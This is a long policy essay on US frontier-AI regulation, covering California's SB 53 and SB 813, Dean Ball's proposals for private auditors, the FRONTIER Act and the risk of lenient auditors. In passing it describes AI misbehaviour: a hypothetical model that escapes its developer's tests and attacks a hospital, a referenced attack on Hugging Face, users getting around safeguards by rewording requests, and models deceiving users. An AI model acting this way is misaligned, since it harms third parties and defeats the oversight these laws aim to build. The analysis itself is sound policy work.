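Soon after the legislature finished with SB 1047, a new AI model made risks that had seemed speculative to Ball seem close enough to justify a modest law. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. After using o1 a little, Ball concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematical reasoning, was "well within sight." He said in 2025 that stronger models of this kind could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

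He also gave political reasons. He and the bill's supporters now understood each other better, and SB 53 caused much less anger than SB 1047, which had brought him calls from journalists in Germany and Japan. He thought the delay had done little harm, because no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weak evidence that the wait was safe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, a year of waiting would usually pass without one, whether or not the law would have helped.

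The release of o1 gave Ball a reason to act sooner, but it also strengthened his objection to compute thresholds, because much of o1's ability came from the time it spent thinking rather than from a bigger training run. SB 53 kept the same threshold, "despite my best efforts," he said. He supported the law even though he expects its central definition to become outdated.

Ball thought SB 53 might be worth passing, even though he did not expect it to win over the public. He told Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, that the average American would not trust AI companies more because of "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk."

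### The proposals of October 2024

Ball was already willing to accept transparency measures. Two weeks after the veto of SB 1047, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in Time. They still disagreed about the bill, but both were very unsure how capable AI would become and thought the public could not decide what to regulate without knowing what companies were building. They argued that if only the labs and a few senior officials knew about a system able to change the world, the resulting imbalance of power would be incompatible with republican government.

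They made four proposals, which a government could impose or companies could adopt voluntarily. Under one, a lab would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, without revealing the methods behind it. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement to keep the lab anonymous. Under another, each lab would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from faults and citizens could see what values a widely used system had.

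They also wanted labs to publish their safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least not cause a catastrophe. Scientists could criticise a safety case, but no official would have to approve it. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers, and proposed starting from the provisions in the final version of SB 1047, which they thought were close to ideal.

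SB 53 enacts only part of this programme. Companies must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and describe their general approach to catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to tell the public when they first discover a dangerous capability, publish a full argument that a particular model is safe, or publish the principles they train a model to follow. The whistleblower section is narrower than the one Ball and Kokotajlo praised, because legislators changed "employee" to "covered employee" late in the process. A software engineer with no safety duties would therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

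The whistleblower protections still have some force. A large developer must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its investigation. If a covered employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

People who support transparency rules may want them for different reasons. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that disclosure could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether more regulation is justified. Someone who expects that evidence to be alarming sees a transparency rule as the first step towards stricter law. Ball values transparency partly because it helps whichever way AI develops. These supporters could disagree once companies disclose something frightening, because they would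 then have to decide whether officials should be able to stop a release.

### Why regulate the company?

Ball set out his alternative to compute thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House. They propose that the law cover companies based on traits such as their spending on AI research, instead of covering each model that passes a technical threshold. Their sample text would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so this year.

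They object to compute thresholds, first, because training compute has become a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small version of o1, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A company can also run dozens of small models together. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover ordinary models from smaller companies.

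Training compute is also hard to define. It is unclear whether to count the computing used when one model writes training data for another, or when a training run fails and restarts. If a model continued to learn after release, all the computing that its users paid for might count as training. Each state could answer these questions differently, so the same model might fall under the law in California but not in New York. Companies would also have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and regulators might respond with intrusive audits that do nothing for safety.

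A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would discourage labs from looking for those abilities, because finding one would bring legal duties that a lab could avoid by never looking. Governments still depend on the labs for much of what they know about the risks, so Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply before anyone has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

Some risks, such as a spy stealing a powerful training method or an employee sabotaging the systems meant to detect dangerous behaviour, do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise as a whole because poor management can make a safe product risky overnight. A pill, by contrast, is unlikely to become more dangerous because of anything its manufacturer does after shipping it. An AI company's service is more like a bank's product,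 because it changes constantly and attackers keep finding new ways round its safeguards.

Research spending is also easier to check than compute. According to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Ball, companies can deduct research spending from their taxes, so they already record it and have a reason to overstate it rather than hide it.

Suppose one lab spends $3 billion a year and builds many small models, each below the compute threshold. Another spends $300 million, mostly on a single training run above the threshold. The compute rule would cover the smaller lab and miss the larger one, while the spending rule would do the reverse.

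But the spending rule has the same kind of weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan find in compute thresholds. If AI does much of the research, a small company might build a dangerous system for far less than $1 billion. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law might then be necessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue only that lawmakers would have to update a spending threshold less often, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. SB 53 combines the two approaches, using compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them have the heaviest duties.

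Ball and Ramakrishnan are more hostile to laws on how people use AI. Their main example is Texas's HB 1709, which lawmakers considered until March 2025. At least a dozen states had similar bills. HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a company might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Thousands of ordinary businesses would have borne these costs, and some might have avoided AI. Yet the law would have done little about a model that deceives its users, because users usually can't detect or fix such a fault.

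### A national rule or fifty state laws?

An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was closer to SB 1047. It covered models above the 10^26 threshold, models that cost about $100 million to train, and some smaller ones that cost at least $5 million, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Under that agreement, large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has taken up a frontier AI safety bill, SB 315, and Michigan also has one.

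These laws have revived an old American argument about whether states should act as laboratories, testing different rules so that others can copy the successful ones. California's experience partly supports the idea. The failure of SB 1047 led to a study, the study led to SB 53, and New York then moved towards California's version. But AI companies usually release one model for the whole country. If New York requires a report within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, a company may report to both within 72 hours. The strictest state then sets the rule for everyone, and nobody can compare its results with those of a state without such a rule.

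Newsom welcomes California's influence on AI policy elsewhere. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he spoke of shaping AI policies "beyond our borders" while there was no comprehensive federal framework. A Texan who dislikes California's rules can't vote there, which is a good democratic argument for a single national law.

The Trump administration has tried to hold back state laws without waiting for Congress, starting with an executive order in December 2025. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested each of these moves, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress clearly can displace state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

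In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would pair a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development with twice-yearly audits of the frontier labs. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

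Similar transparency rules in several states add little cost, because a company can publish one safety framework for all of them. A dozen different versions of HB 1709 would cost far more and would apply to every business that uses AI. Someone who shares Ball's views therefore has good reason to want Congress to block laws like HB 1709, but much less reason to want it to block SB 53 without a replacement.

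SB 53 also allows California to avoid duplication by accepting a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own, if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. A company that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also violate state law. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had asked for much more, urging Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The policy researcher Miles Brundage replied that OpenAI had never proposed coherent principles for federal regulation, and suspected that it just wanted fewer bills. Ball supported SB 53 before he joined OpenAI, which has a direct interest in what he now argues about preemption.

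Ball, Hammond and the Institute for Progress focus on different remedies. Ball accepts a state law that makes large companies disclose their safety work, although he and Ramakrishnan worry about a patchwork of state laws. Hammond mainly wants federal officials to monitor the labs. State reporting rules could supply some of the same information, but a state emergency office has no access to intelligence about foreign projects and can't direct federal agencies. The institute would offer companies federal land in exchange for better security. This avoids a general mandate, but it wouldn't bind companies that decline the offer.

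### Does disclosure change what companies do?

The effect of SB 53 is hard to measure because the leading labs already published much of what it requires. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports Anthropic's argument that the bill would formalise what it and other AI companies already did. If so, the law will change little at the most careful labs, but it could matter more at the others, since the legislature found that not every developer was reporting consistently or in enough detail. The law also gives legal force to promises that a company could previously drop whenever a competitor got ahead.

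On 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must release the first official figures on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office must combine the incidents and remove the companies' names, and the original reports are exempt from public records requests. A very low total could mean that companies were careful, that they failed to report, or that few events met the narrow definition of an incident. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports, which might help to distinguish between these explanations.

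A better test would compare each company's safety framework and model reports before and after the law took effect in January 2026. If companies that had published little began to run new tests or delay risky releases, while labs that already published made no similar change, that would suggest the law had worked. If those companies only wrote longer documents, the law would have improved public knowledge but not safety.

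The officials who receive safety information also have to be able to use it. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months, even when nothing has changed. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that approves of the law's narrow scope, fears these reports will become "a bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real dangers unless officials analyse them. Hammond's concern about state capacity also applies, because an office without AI specialists may miss an alarming paragraph in a long filing.

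### Can a company comply on paper?

A company could obey SB 53 without becoming any safer, because it chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards and can describe them in general terms. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less, because it punishes a company for breaking its own framework. A lab takes a legal risk if it commits to delay any model that fails a particular test, but almost none if it says it will "consider appropriate measures". Transformer concluded that, without the audits legislators had removed, enforcement was more "trust" than "verify" and depended heavily on insiders willing to speak up.

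Supporters of the law can reply that companies face consequences for making their frameworks vague. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so journalists, customers and rival labs can see which commitments it has dropped. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Ball also thinks that having to write a public plan forces a company to consider the risks seriously.

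Published plans may matter most in court. Transformer points out that judges and juries could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. If four labs tested whether their models could help with biological weapons and a fifth did not, a victim's lawyers could use the four labs' plans as evidence against the fifth. The possible damages would be far larger than SB 53's $1 million penalty. Ordinary lawsuits would then bring back some of the pressure of SB 1047, but only after someone had been hurt and only up to what the company could pay.

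## Could private auditors oversee AI companies?

SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks but doesn't provide for anyone to check that the companies follow them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) had already proposed a way to add such checks without creating a conventional regulator. Government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify the AI companies that met them. In return, certified companies would gain protection from many lawsuits. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea to state legislatures and Congress. Fathom calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, and most of the resulting bills use that name.

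### How the 2025 plan would work

A legislature would set up a commission of outside experts and officials from technical agencies such as NIST. The commission would license private bodies that showed technical skill and independence from the AI industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. An AI company could then seek certification from a body of its choice and accept a yearly audit, but no company would have to join.

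Companies that joined would get a "safe harbor" from tort claims, which are lawsuits over injuries or lost property. It would cover harm that customers caused by misusing a company's model. A company would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body could also withdraw it from a company that stopped meeting the standards.

The commission would oversee the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. Every company that body had certified would then lose its protection. In Ball's example, Companies A and B both choose the most lenient body, and B's model causes a major harm. A loses its protection too, although its own models caused no harm. Ball hopes this threat would keep companies away from lax auditors. He calls it "a blunt instrument", and officials might hesitate to use it because it is so blunt. If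 one body certified most of the leading labs, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

Ball wants several private bodies because he sees no reason to give government a monopoly on regulation when Americans value competition almost everywhere else. Competing bodies might keep down the cost of audits and invent better methods, such as AI agents that monitor a lab continuously. He took much of this from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. He also expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than an agency would, and to find philanthropic money when Congress won't pay. They could also pass safety information between rival labs that might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

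### From certification to a lawsuit

Suppose an auditor certifies an AI company in January. In June a customer gets around the safeguards on the company's model and uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital loses $40 million to repairs and cancelled operations, and the police never find the attacker.

Under ordinary law, the hospital could sue the AI company for negligence, but it would have to prove that the company had failed to take reasonable care and that this had caused the loss. The hospital might not win, but the company would have some reason to settle. Under Ball's plan, a court would dismiss the claim unless the hospital could show recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The hospital would then bear the whole $40 million unless its own insurance covered the loss.

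The result would depend on how badly the company had behaved. If an employee had overlooked one warning about the customer, that might be ordinary negligence, and the hospital would get nothing. If managers had seen ten warnings and told the auditor there were none, the company would lose its protection because they had lied. It would also lose its protection if the model had escaped from the company's own tests and attacked the hospital without any customer's help. Ball's plan would therefore have left OpenAI open to a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face.

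Ball also offers weaker versions of the protection. It could stop at a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. The hospital would still get nothing, but the victims of a $2 billion attack could sue. Or a court could presume that a certified company had been careful and let the victim prove otherwise. This presumption might change little, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. Ball expects some companies would then see too little benefit in joining.

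### Does the protection make companies careless?

The usual objection is that a company takes less care if it doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes. The Institute for Law & AI made the case for lawsuits in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on the study that led to SB 53. It argued that liability "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves the choice of precautions to AI companies, which often know best which are worth the money.

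For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that customers will use a model to do $100 million of damage, and that a $2 million monitoring system would halve that chance. The system would prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year. A company that expected to pay for the damage would buy it, but one protected from liability would have much less reason to unless its auditor insisted. The protection moves the decision from the company to the auditor. That may work well for known dangers, but if an engineer notices a new one, there may be nobody with a financial reason to fix it.

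Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He imagines that people are still apes and someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. If the spring's owner had to pay for every later misuse of intelligence, nobody could afford to sell the water. He also thinks victims' lawyers would go after the richest company instead of the one most at fault. Manus, a Chinese AI agent, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone in America, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it had done little wrong.

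The phone comparison leaves out that an AI company's own systems process each request, whereas a phone company would have to listen to its customers' calls to detect a fraud. Ball himself lists monitoring for illegal requests among the tasks that only developers can perform. He also notes that victims receive only about half of the money that courts award in tort cases, compared with about 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme replaced lawsuits with payments from a fund. Ball's plan has no such fund, so the hospital would lose its claim and get nothing in exchange.

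His better argument is that certification would require more care than the law does now. If auditors set and enforced high standards, fewer hospitals would suffer attacks. The case for the plan therefore depends mostly on how strict the auditors would be.

### What happened to SB 813

California's SB 813 was the main attempt to put the plan into law. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it and Fathom sponsored it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), under an early version the state attorney general would have designated the private bodies, and certification would have blocked all claims for injury or property damage except those over intentional misconduct.

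This went much further than Ball's paper, because it covered accidents as well as misuse and protected the businesses that used a model as well as its developer. In one of the committee's examples, a company notices serious faults in the certified AI that drives its cars but keeps using the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the AI developer. Ball's paper leaves out self-driving cars. In another example, a certified chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, and the bill would have restricted the family's right to sue. Ball thinks the threat of such lawsuits made OpenAI more careful.

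The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers are seldom allies, but both opposed the bill. McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. By January 2026, the main provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included even the presumption.

Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating verification organisations. Companies don't have to hire one, and those that do get no immunity. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not as conclusive. The hospital in the earlier example could therefore sue, the AI company could present its audit as evidence of care, and the hospital could argue that the audit missed the problem.

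Other states have moved cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026. Connecticut is setting up a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations, and Fathom says that approval from one of these organisations will help companies defend themselves in private lawsuits. Illinois legislators went further in one respect by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

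### What Ball proposed in June 2026

Ball revised the plan in *What Should Be Done*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional on 26 June 2026, after the Trump administration had begun to restrict the release of new models. He had not yet started at OpenAI and said the views were his own.

Ball's proposal builds on the safety frameworks that the labs already publish. He wants Congress to turn the state laws that require these frameworks into a federal law, and then have private auditors check that each lab follows its own framework. A federal agency or a council of appointed officials would certify the auditors, who could specialise in cyberattacks, biological risks or recursive self-improvement.

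Recursive self-improvement is a large part of his case for audits. The labs plan to devote much of their computing power to AI systems that do AI research, and a lab could use a powerful model for this work for months before the public saw it. A rule about released models would not cover that period. If a lab's framework requires a senior manager to approve any model before it starts improving other models, an auditor inside the lab could check the date of the approval, read the test results the manager saw, and search the computer logs for earlier use. The published framework alone would not show whether the lab had followed this rule.

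Protection from lawsuits was the main reason to join in the 2025 paper, but it is only one option in the essay. Government could also require the largest labs to be certified, or buy AI only from certified companies. Ball also expects that insurers and large corporate customers would avoid a lab without a certificate. He prefers private auditors to civil servants because the auditors could pay higher salaries, get computing power quickly and win trust abroad more easily than an arm of the US government.

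Ball admits that an auditor who checks a lab against its own framework can't make a weak framework strong. A lab that promised only to "consider" delaying a dangerous model could consider it, release the model anyway, and still pass its audit. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the labs are best placed to write good ones, and that time is short. After a few years, he thinks, auditors would have seen enough inside the labs that they or a government agency could write common standards.

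Fathom wants more than this from the start. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of its staff called for "an independent crash test" of AI products, not just a check that a lab has kept its word. Such a test is a stronger safeguard if the tester knows what to test for, but Ball says nobody fully knows that.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which replaced their draft Great American AI Act and combines both kinds of check. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their frameworks. Those with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to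 hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines "good enough" as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model had a 1 percent chance of helping someone do $5 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $50 billion. On a simple reading, the model would pass if the auditor put its benefits at $60 billion and fail if the auditor put them at $40 billion. Nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well, so two honest auditors could easily disagree.

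An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, but the order would expire unless renewed, and the company could challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This fits Ball's aim of giving government a limited role. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on the same subjects, including those in SB 53.

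| Plan | Must companies take part? | What would the auditor check? | What would the company gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's 2025 paper | No | Whether the company meets the private body's standards | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse |
| SB 813 as signed | No | The risks of an AI system and the company's controls | Evidence that a court may consider |
| Ball's June 2026 essay | Possibly | Whether the company follows its own framework and controls recursive self-improvement | Possibly legal protection, government contracts or easier insurance |
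| FRONTIER Act | Yes, above the spending and revenue thresholds | Whether the company follows its framework and, for the largest, whether its safeguards are adequate | One federal rule in place of several state ones |

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King, a research fellow at FAI, called the bill the most promising proposal so far. Fathom welcomed it too, but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill was still before House committees in early September. Leading AI companies have meanwhile agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House.

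### Would auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

In most of these plans, the AI company chooses and pays its auditor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw, because an auditor with high standards may lose customers.

The small number of frontier labs makes the problem worse. Suppose an auditor has five clients that pay equal fees, and one threatens to leave unless the auditor overlooks a failed test. The auditor loses a fifth of its income if it refuses, and all of it if it gives in and the government finds out and revokes its licence. An auditor that cared only about money would give in whenever it thought the chance of losing its licence was below 20 percent. With 100 clients, it would give in only if the chance was below 1 percent. An auditor of frontier labs could never have 100 clients, so officials would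 have to be much better at catching it.

Credit-rating agencies had similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages into bonds and needed high ratings to sell them to cautious investors. The bank chose the agency and paid its fee, so a strict agency could lose the work to a rival. Regulators added to the demand by writing ratings into their rules on what financial firms could hold, much as a legal shield would add to the demand for AI certificates. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

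Ball counts on competition to improve auditing, but it seems to have made credit ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as the agency Fitch won more business, its two larger rivals gave companies' bonds higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less accurately. The rating agencies had little reason to fear being closed down. Congress gave a federal regulator more power over them in 2006 but barred it from regulating their methods. Ball's commission, by contrast, could close an auditor down for negligence, though this would deter auditors only if they believed the commission would do it.

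Private certification has worked better for electrical goods. Fathom modelled its plan on Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified products such as light bulbs for more than a century, according to Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation*. Manufacturers pay for those tests too, but fire insurers backed the laboratory in its early years, and they lost money when a faulty product burned down a building. Electrical goods are also easier to test. A laboratory can overload a lamp until it fails, and other lamps from the same factory will behave in much the same way. But an AI model may refuse a dangerous request and then answer the same request in different words, and its developer may change it a week after the audit.

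LawAI would make AI companies buy liability insurance, so an insurer that misjudged a lab would lose its own money. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers' safety controls exist, so they can't price the risk. They would probably need auditors to find out. The incentives would still be better, because an insurer that hired an auditor would want bad news early. Insurance would help less with the largest catastrophes, which could bankrupt the insurer as well.

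Government could also choose the auditors itself. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory than auditors the factories had hired, and that the factories polluted less. The new rules for AI auditors are weaker. SB 813 forbids a fee that depends on the result, but a company can still replace an auditor it finds too strict.

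### Who could do the audits, and who would check them?

Few organisations could audit a frontier lab today. Fathom told the California committee in 2025 that only a handful had the necessary expertise, and counted itself among them. Ball's June essay lists several groups that could form the start of an industry, including the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, and AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists Fathom and an AI insurance company among AVERI's funders. Current and former employees of the labs have also given AVERI money. Fathom takes no money from companies.

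The cost of the work could also make auditors depend on the labs. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI paid for them. An auditor watching several labs all year would need far more tokens, and the companies it audited might be the cheapest source.

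The government would still need to understand AI if private auditors oversaw the companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors. Before granting a licence, the official would have to find that every part of the applicant's plan was adequate, which would require knowing which tests reveal a dangerous ability and which safeguards stop it. The official would also have to revoke the licence of any auditor whose methods had become obsolete. If a verified model proved too dangerous, someone would have to work out whether the auditor had missed the problem or the lab had ignored the auditor's advice. The bill allows panels of outside experts to help.

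Ball wrote in June that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any experience with frontier AI. He gave this as a reason to doubt that officials could write a good safety standard soon, but the same officials would have to tell a good auditor from a bad one. That job is easier, since a few experts can supervise auditors who employ hundreds, but it still needs the state capacity that Hammond wants. CAISI already tests frontier models, so it could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, as the inspectors did in Gujarat. It would need the same access to the labs' models as the auditors, and enough money to run the tests.

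## Where do they disagree with accelerationists and other libertarians?

Hammond and Ball want most of what accelerationists want. They expect AI to make people richer and healthier, they dislike licensing, and they want the United States to build power plants and data centres faster. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known statement of accelerationism, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023). According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, he argued that regulation had stifled human ingenuity and that the only way forward was to develop new technology faster, above all AI. Two months earlier, Hammond had written in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that accelerationists "have the long view of history on their side."

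Ball has worked towards some of the same goals. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he counted progress on nuclear energy and on connecting projects to the grid among the AI Action Plan's successes. In early 2025 he was the accelerationist Brian Chau's guest on *DEI Comes for AI in Texas*, an episode of the podcast From the New World about the kind of state bill that both men opposed.

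Both groups also fear that the state will keep AI for itself. Andreessen has said that Biden officials told him in 2024 not to bother funding AI start-ups, because the government would work with only two or three large companies. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, and that he would say so whoever was president.

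### Are catastrophic risks real?

In his manifesto, Andreessen includes "existential risk" among the slogans of what he sees as a long campaign to demoralise society about technology. He also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives," because people will die of diseases that AI would have cured sooner. If AI-designed medicines would save 120,000 lives a year, for example, a licensing system that delayed them by three months would lead to 30,000 more deaths. This is a serious argument against licensing but a weak one against a transparency rule, which doesn't delay releases.

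Chau is harsher in his newsletter, From the New World. He criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Chau calls this forecast "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality." He argues that research fields follow an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the remaining problems get harder. He thinks the difficulty of fundamental AI research is already increasing faster than the tools for it are improving.

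Even if he is right about the shape of the curve, the shape doesn't show where progress will level off. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 on some scale of hacking ability, an S-curve that levels off at 50 would never produce a dangerous model, but one that levels off at 90 would. The two curves could look almost the same until progress passed 40.

Ball doesn't expect AI to kill everyone either, so he and Chau disagree mainly about human misuse. New evidence about misuse emerged in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from general release. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined an effort to repair the flaws Mythos had found, and the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting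 with the heads of banks. Some people doubted that the model was so dangerous.

Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that an attacker with little skill could use them for extensive cyberattacks (Frazier, 2026, *The End of the AI Binary*). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar with posts at the Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute, which both favour free markets, stresses that the likely targets are poorly defended. Private owners, many of them small firms, hold 50 to 85 percent of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, and some run software so old that its makers no longer repair it. A 2025 inspector general's report found that even the US Navy had made "minimal progress" in fixing its cyber weaknesses.

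This evidence makes it hard to call the danger imaginary, though it doesn't prove that an attack will do the trillions of dollars of damage in Ball's example.

### Should anyone be able to download the most powerful models?

The effective accelerationists, or e/acc, believe that people learn to handle a technology only by using it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the movement as clearer about what it opposes than what it wants. One founder, Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* lists Andreessen among the powerful people in tech who have embraced the movement's ideas.

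Many accelerationists take learning by doing to mean publishing a model's weights as soon as training ends. They argue that hackers then find its weaknesses, everyone improves their defences, and no company or government can control who uses it. In 2023, Hammond used the hacker George Hotz as an example of this view. He agreed that open models would be an essential check on a monopoly by the state or a few large companies. But he warned that if the means of attack spread faster than defences, "open source maximalism could even jeopardize the cause of freedom itself," because frightened people would accept the surveillance state that Hotz feared.

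In his *Ninety-five theses*, Hammond predicted that within two years frontier models would have abilities that even many supporters of open source would consider too dangerous to release openly. Anthropic's Mythos appeared about two years later. The company's decision to withhold the model is weak evidence for the prediction, because Anthropic had never championed open source. Ball's change of tone is better evidence. He entered AI policy partly to defend open models, and now calls himself a "spiritual supporter" of them who finds "the economics and the national security realities" "pretty rough."

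Ball makes an exception for robots. A company that makes lawnmowers will never train its own frontier model, so free models could help thousands of such firms build machines that move and act intelligently. He can't imagine these models raising the same security concerns as a model that writes malware.

Keeping a model closed only delays wide access to its capabilities. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, estimates in his essay *Failing the Future* that widely available models are usually about nine months behind the best ones. On that estimate, anyone could have a model like Mythos by early 2027. The delay is almost useless unless hospitals and power companies repair their software in those months. In an interview with The Blaze (2026), Hammond similarly said it was fortunate that a friendly American company had built such a system first, because the country could strengthen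 its defences before others caught up.

### What is the state for?

Andreessen names "statism" and central planning among the enemies of progress. Yet he also wants America and its allies to be militarily strong, and in another essay from 2023 he said that governments should work with companies to use AI for defence against criminals and terrorists. Like Ball, he accepts a state that protects people from attack, but they disagree about whether this includes regulating the companies whose products an attacker might use.

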